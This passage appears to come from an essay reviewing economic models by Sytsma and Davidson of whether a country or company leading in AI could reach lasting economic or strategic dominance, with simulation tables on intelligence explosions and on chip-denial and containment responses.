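| Intelligence explosion present | 1,942 | 96% |
| Hardware reinvestment, without an explosion | 80 | 4% |
| Deployment and learning, without an explosion | 2 | 0.1% |

A longer head start made large wealth gaps more common. With quickly adjusting capital, the leader became a hundred times richer than its rival in 46% of simulations with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year head start. The share of simulations in which the two sides tended to converge hardly changed.

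Much of this depends on the ranges Sytsma chose. A simulation counts as having an intelligence explosion if λ_x is positive, which makes a technological lead self-reinforcing. Sytsma drew λ_x uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about 62% of the simulations assumed an explosion from the start, and the results aren't evidence of how likely one is. Roughly 78% of the simulations with an explosion produced a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Sytsma's leader also started with more hardware, an advantage that A doesn't have.

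Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for lasting economic dominance. It is sufficient in the model because a positive λ_x never weakens, so nothing else in the equations can stop the gap from growing. A real software feedback loop, though, might run out of improvements. The conclusion that an explosion isn't necessary is more useful, because it follows from how the gaps reinforce one another. But that reinforcement can be slow, and very large gaps were rare in the model without an explosion.

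The main model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so a country can keep expanding production by running more AI. While people are still needed, a lead in deployment may be worth more or less than this assumption implies. Suppose AI does a quarter as much work as people. Using 10% more AI then raises the effective labour supply by about 2% with full replacement, or about 3% with imperfect replacement, taking the elasticity of substitution between people and AI to be 2. Once AI does four times as much work as people, the increase is about 8% with full replacement and 7% with imperfect replacement. Sytsma finds that imperfect replacement doesn't necessarily prevent dominance, though it changes how quickly a gap grows.

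### Responding early or late

Sytsma tested what would have happened in the simulations that produced hundredfold gaps if the follower had responded once the leader was five times richer. One response, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and hardware investment. The other, ecosystem containment, makes it harder for the leader to sell its AI abroad. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

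| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial worked much better without an explosion because it could break the loop between income, hardware and deployment. During an explosion, the leader's technology kept improving by itself, so even strong denial mostly just delayed the hundredfold gap, by an average of a little over a year.

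Acting earlier helped most when there was an explosion. In those cases, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early, but it became much less effective as the income gap widened. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well at any of the earlier starting points, and moving from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate. Sytsma's argument that acting early matters more than acting forcefully therefore fits the results with an explosion better than those without one.

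B couldn't carry out most of these policies alone. It would need governments or chip suppliers to cut A off, and they might not see the danger until A's income was well ahead of B's, because the two would have equal hardware.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson's Forethought article asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage simply by growing faster than everyone else. At steady growth rates, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. But Davidson thinks that once robots can build more robots, an economy's growth rate will rise as it gets bigger. If growth is proportional to size, output follows

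Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose two economies that don't trade start with 60% and 40% of world output, and grow at 6% and 4% a year. After ten years, the larger has 69% of the total. After sixteen, it has 93%. The formula gives infinite output soon afterwards, so it can only describe a period before growth runs into physical limits.

If other countries trade with one another, a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. If the United States has 25%, for example, the others' combined economy is three times as large and will outgrow it. Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70% if AI raised its share as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's. A group of allied countries could also hold more than half.

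Even then, the leader might have to give up some output for a while. No country makes everything it needs to produce advanced chips, and a sudden break in trade could cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the remaining output. Davidson thinks the leader might accept the loss if its economy would soon be doubling every year or faster, or might use the threat of ending trade to negotiate better terms.

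He finds the spread of technology a harder obstacle. The leader has to invent new technology while other countries can copy it, and the leader's companies will want to sell them products that make copying easier. AI is also most useful when combined with factories and workers, most of which are in other countries. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, and those robots would build more robots in Germany.

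To outgrow the rest of the world, the leading country would therefore have to block many profitable sales and coordinate well enough internally to stop its companies from getting around the ban. Davidson thinks this could happen if a small group seized power, or if allied countries deliberately excluded authoritarian ones. But if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, a majority of the 51 can later do the same to the rest. Countries might refuse to join such an alliance unless they trusted its members not to turn on them.

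A single company would find it easier to coordinate its decisions, but it would start with far less equipment. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If a company bought $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, its equipment would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's. Davidson originally expected equipment to double about once a year after AI reached human level, close to Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years. He later decided that this growth could be faster, because software might improve so much beforehand that the company would start with AI far above human level.

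A would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If A's equipment doubled every year and B caught up with A's software after four months, A would by then have only about 26% more equipment than it started with.
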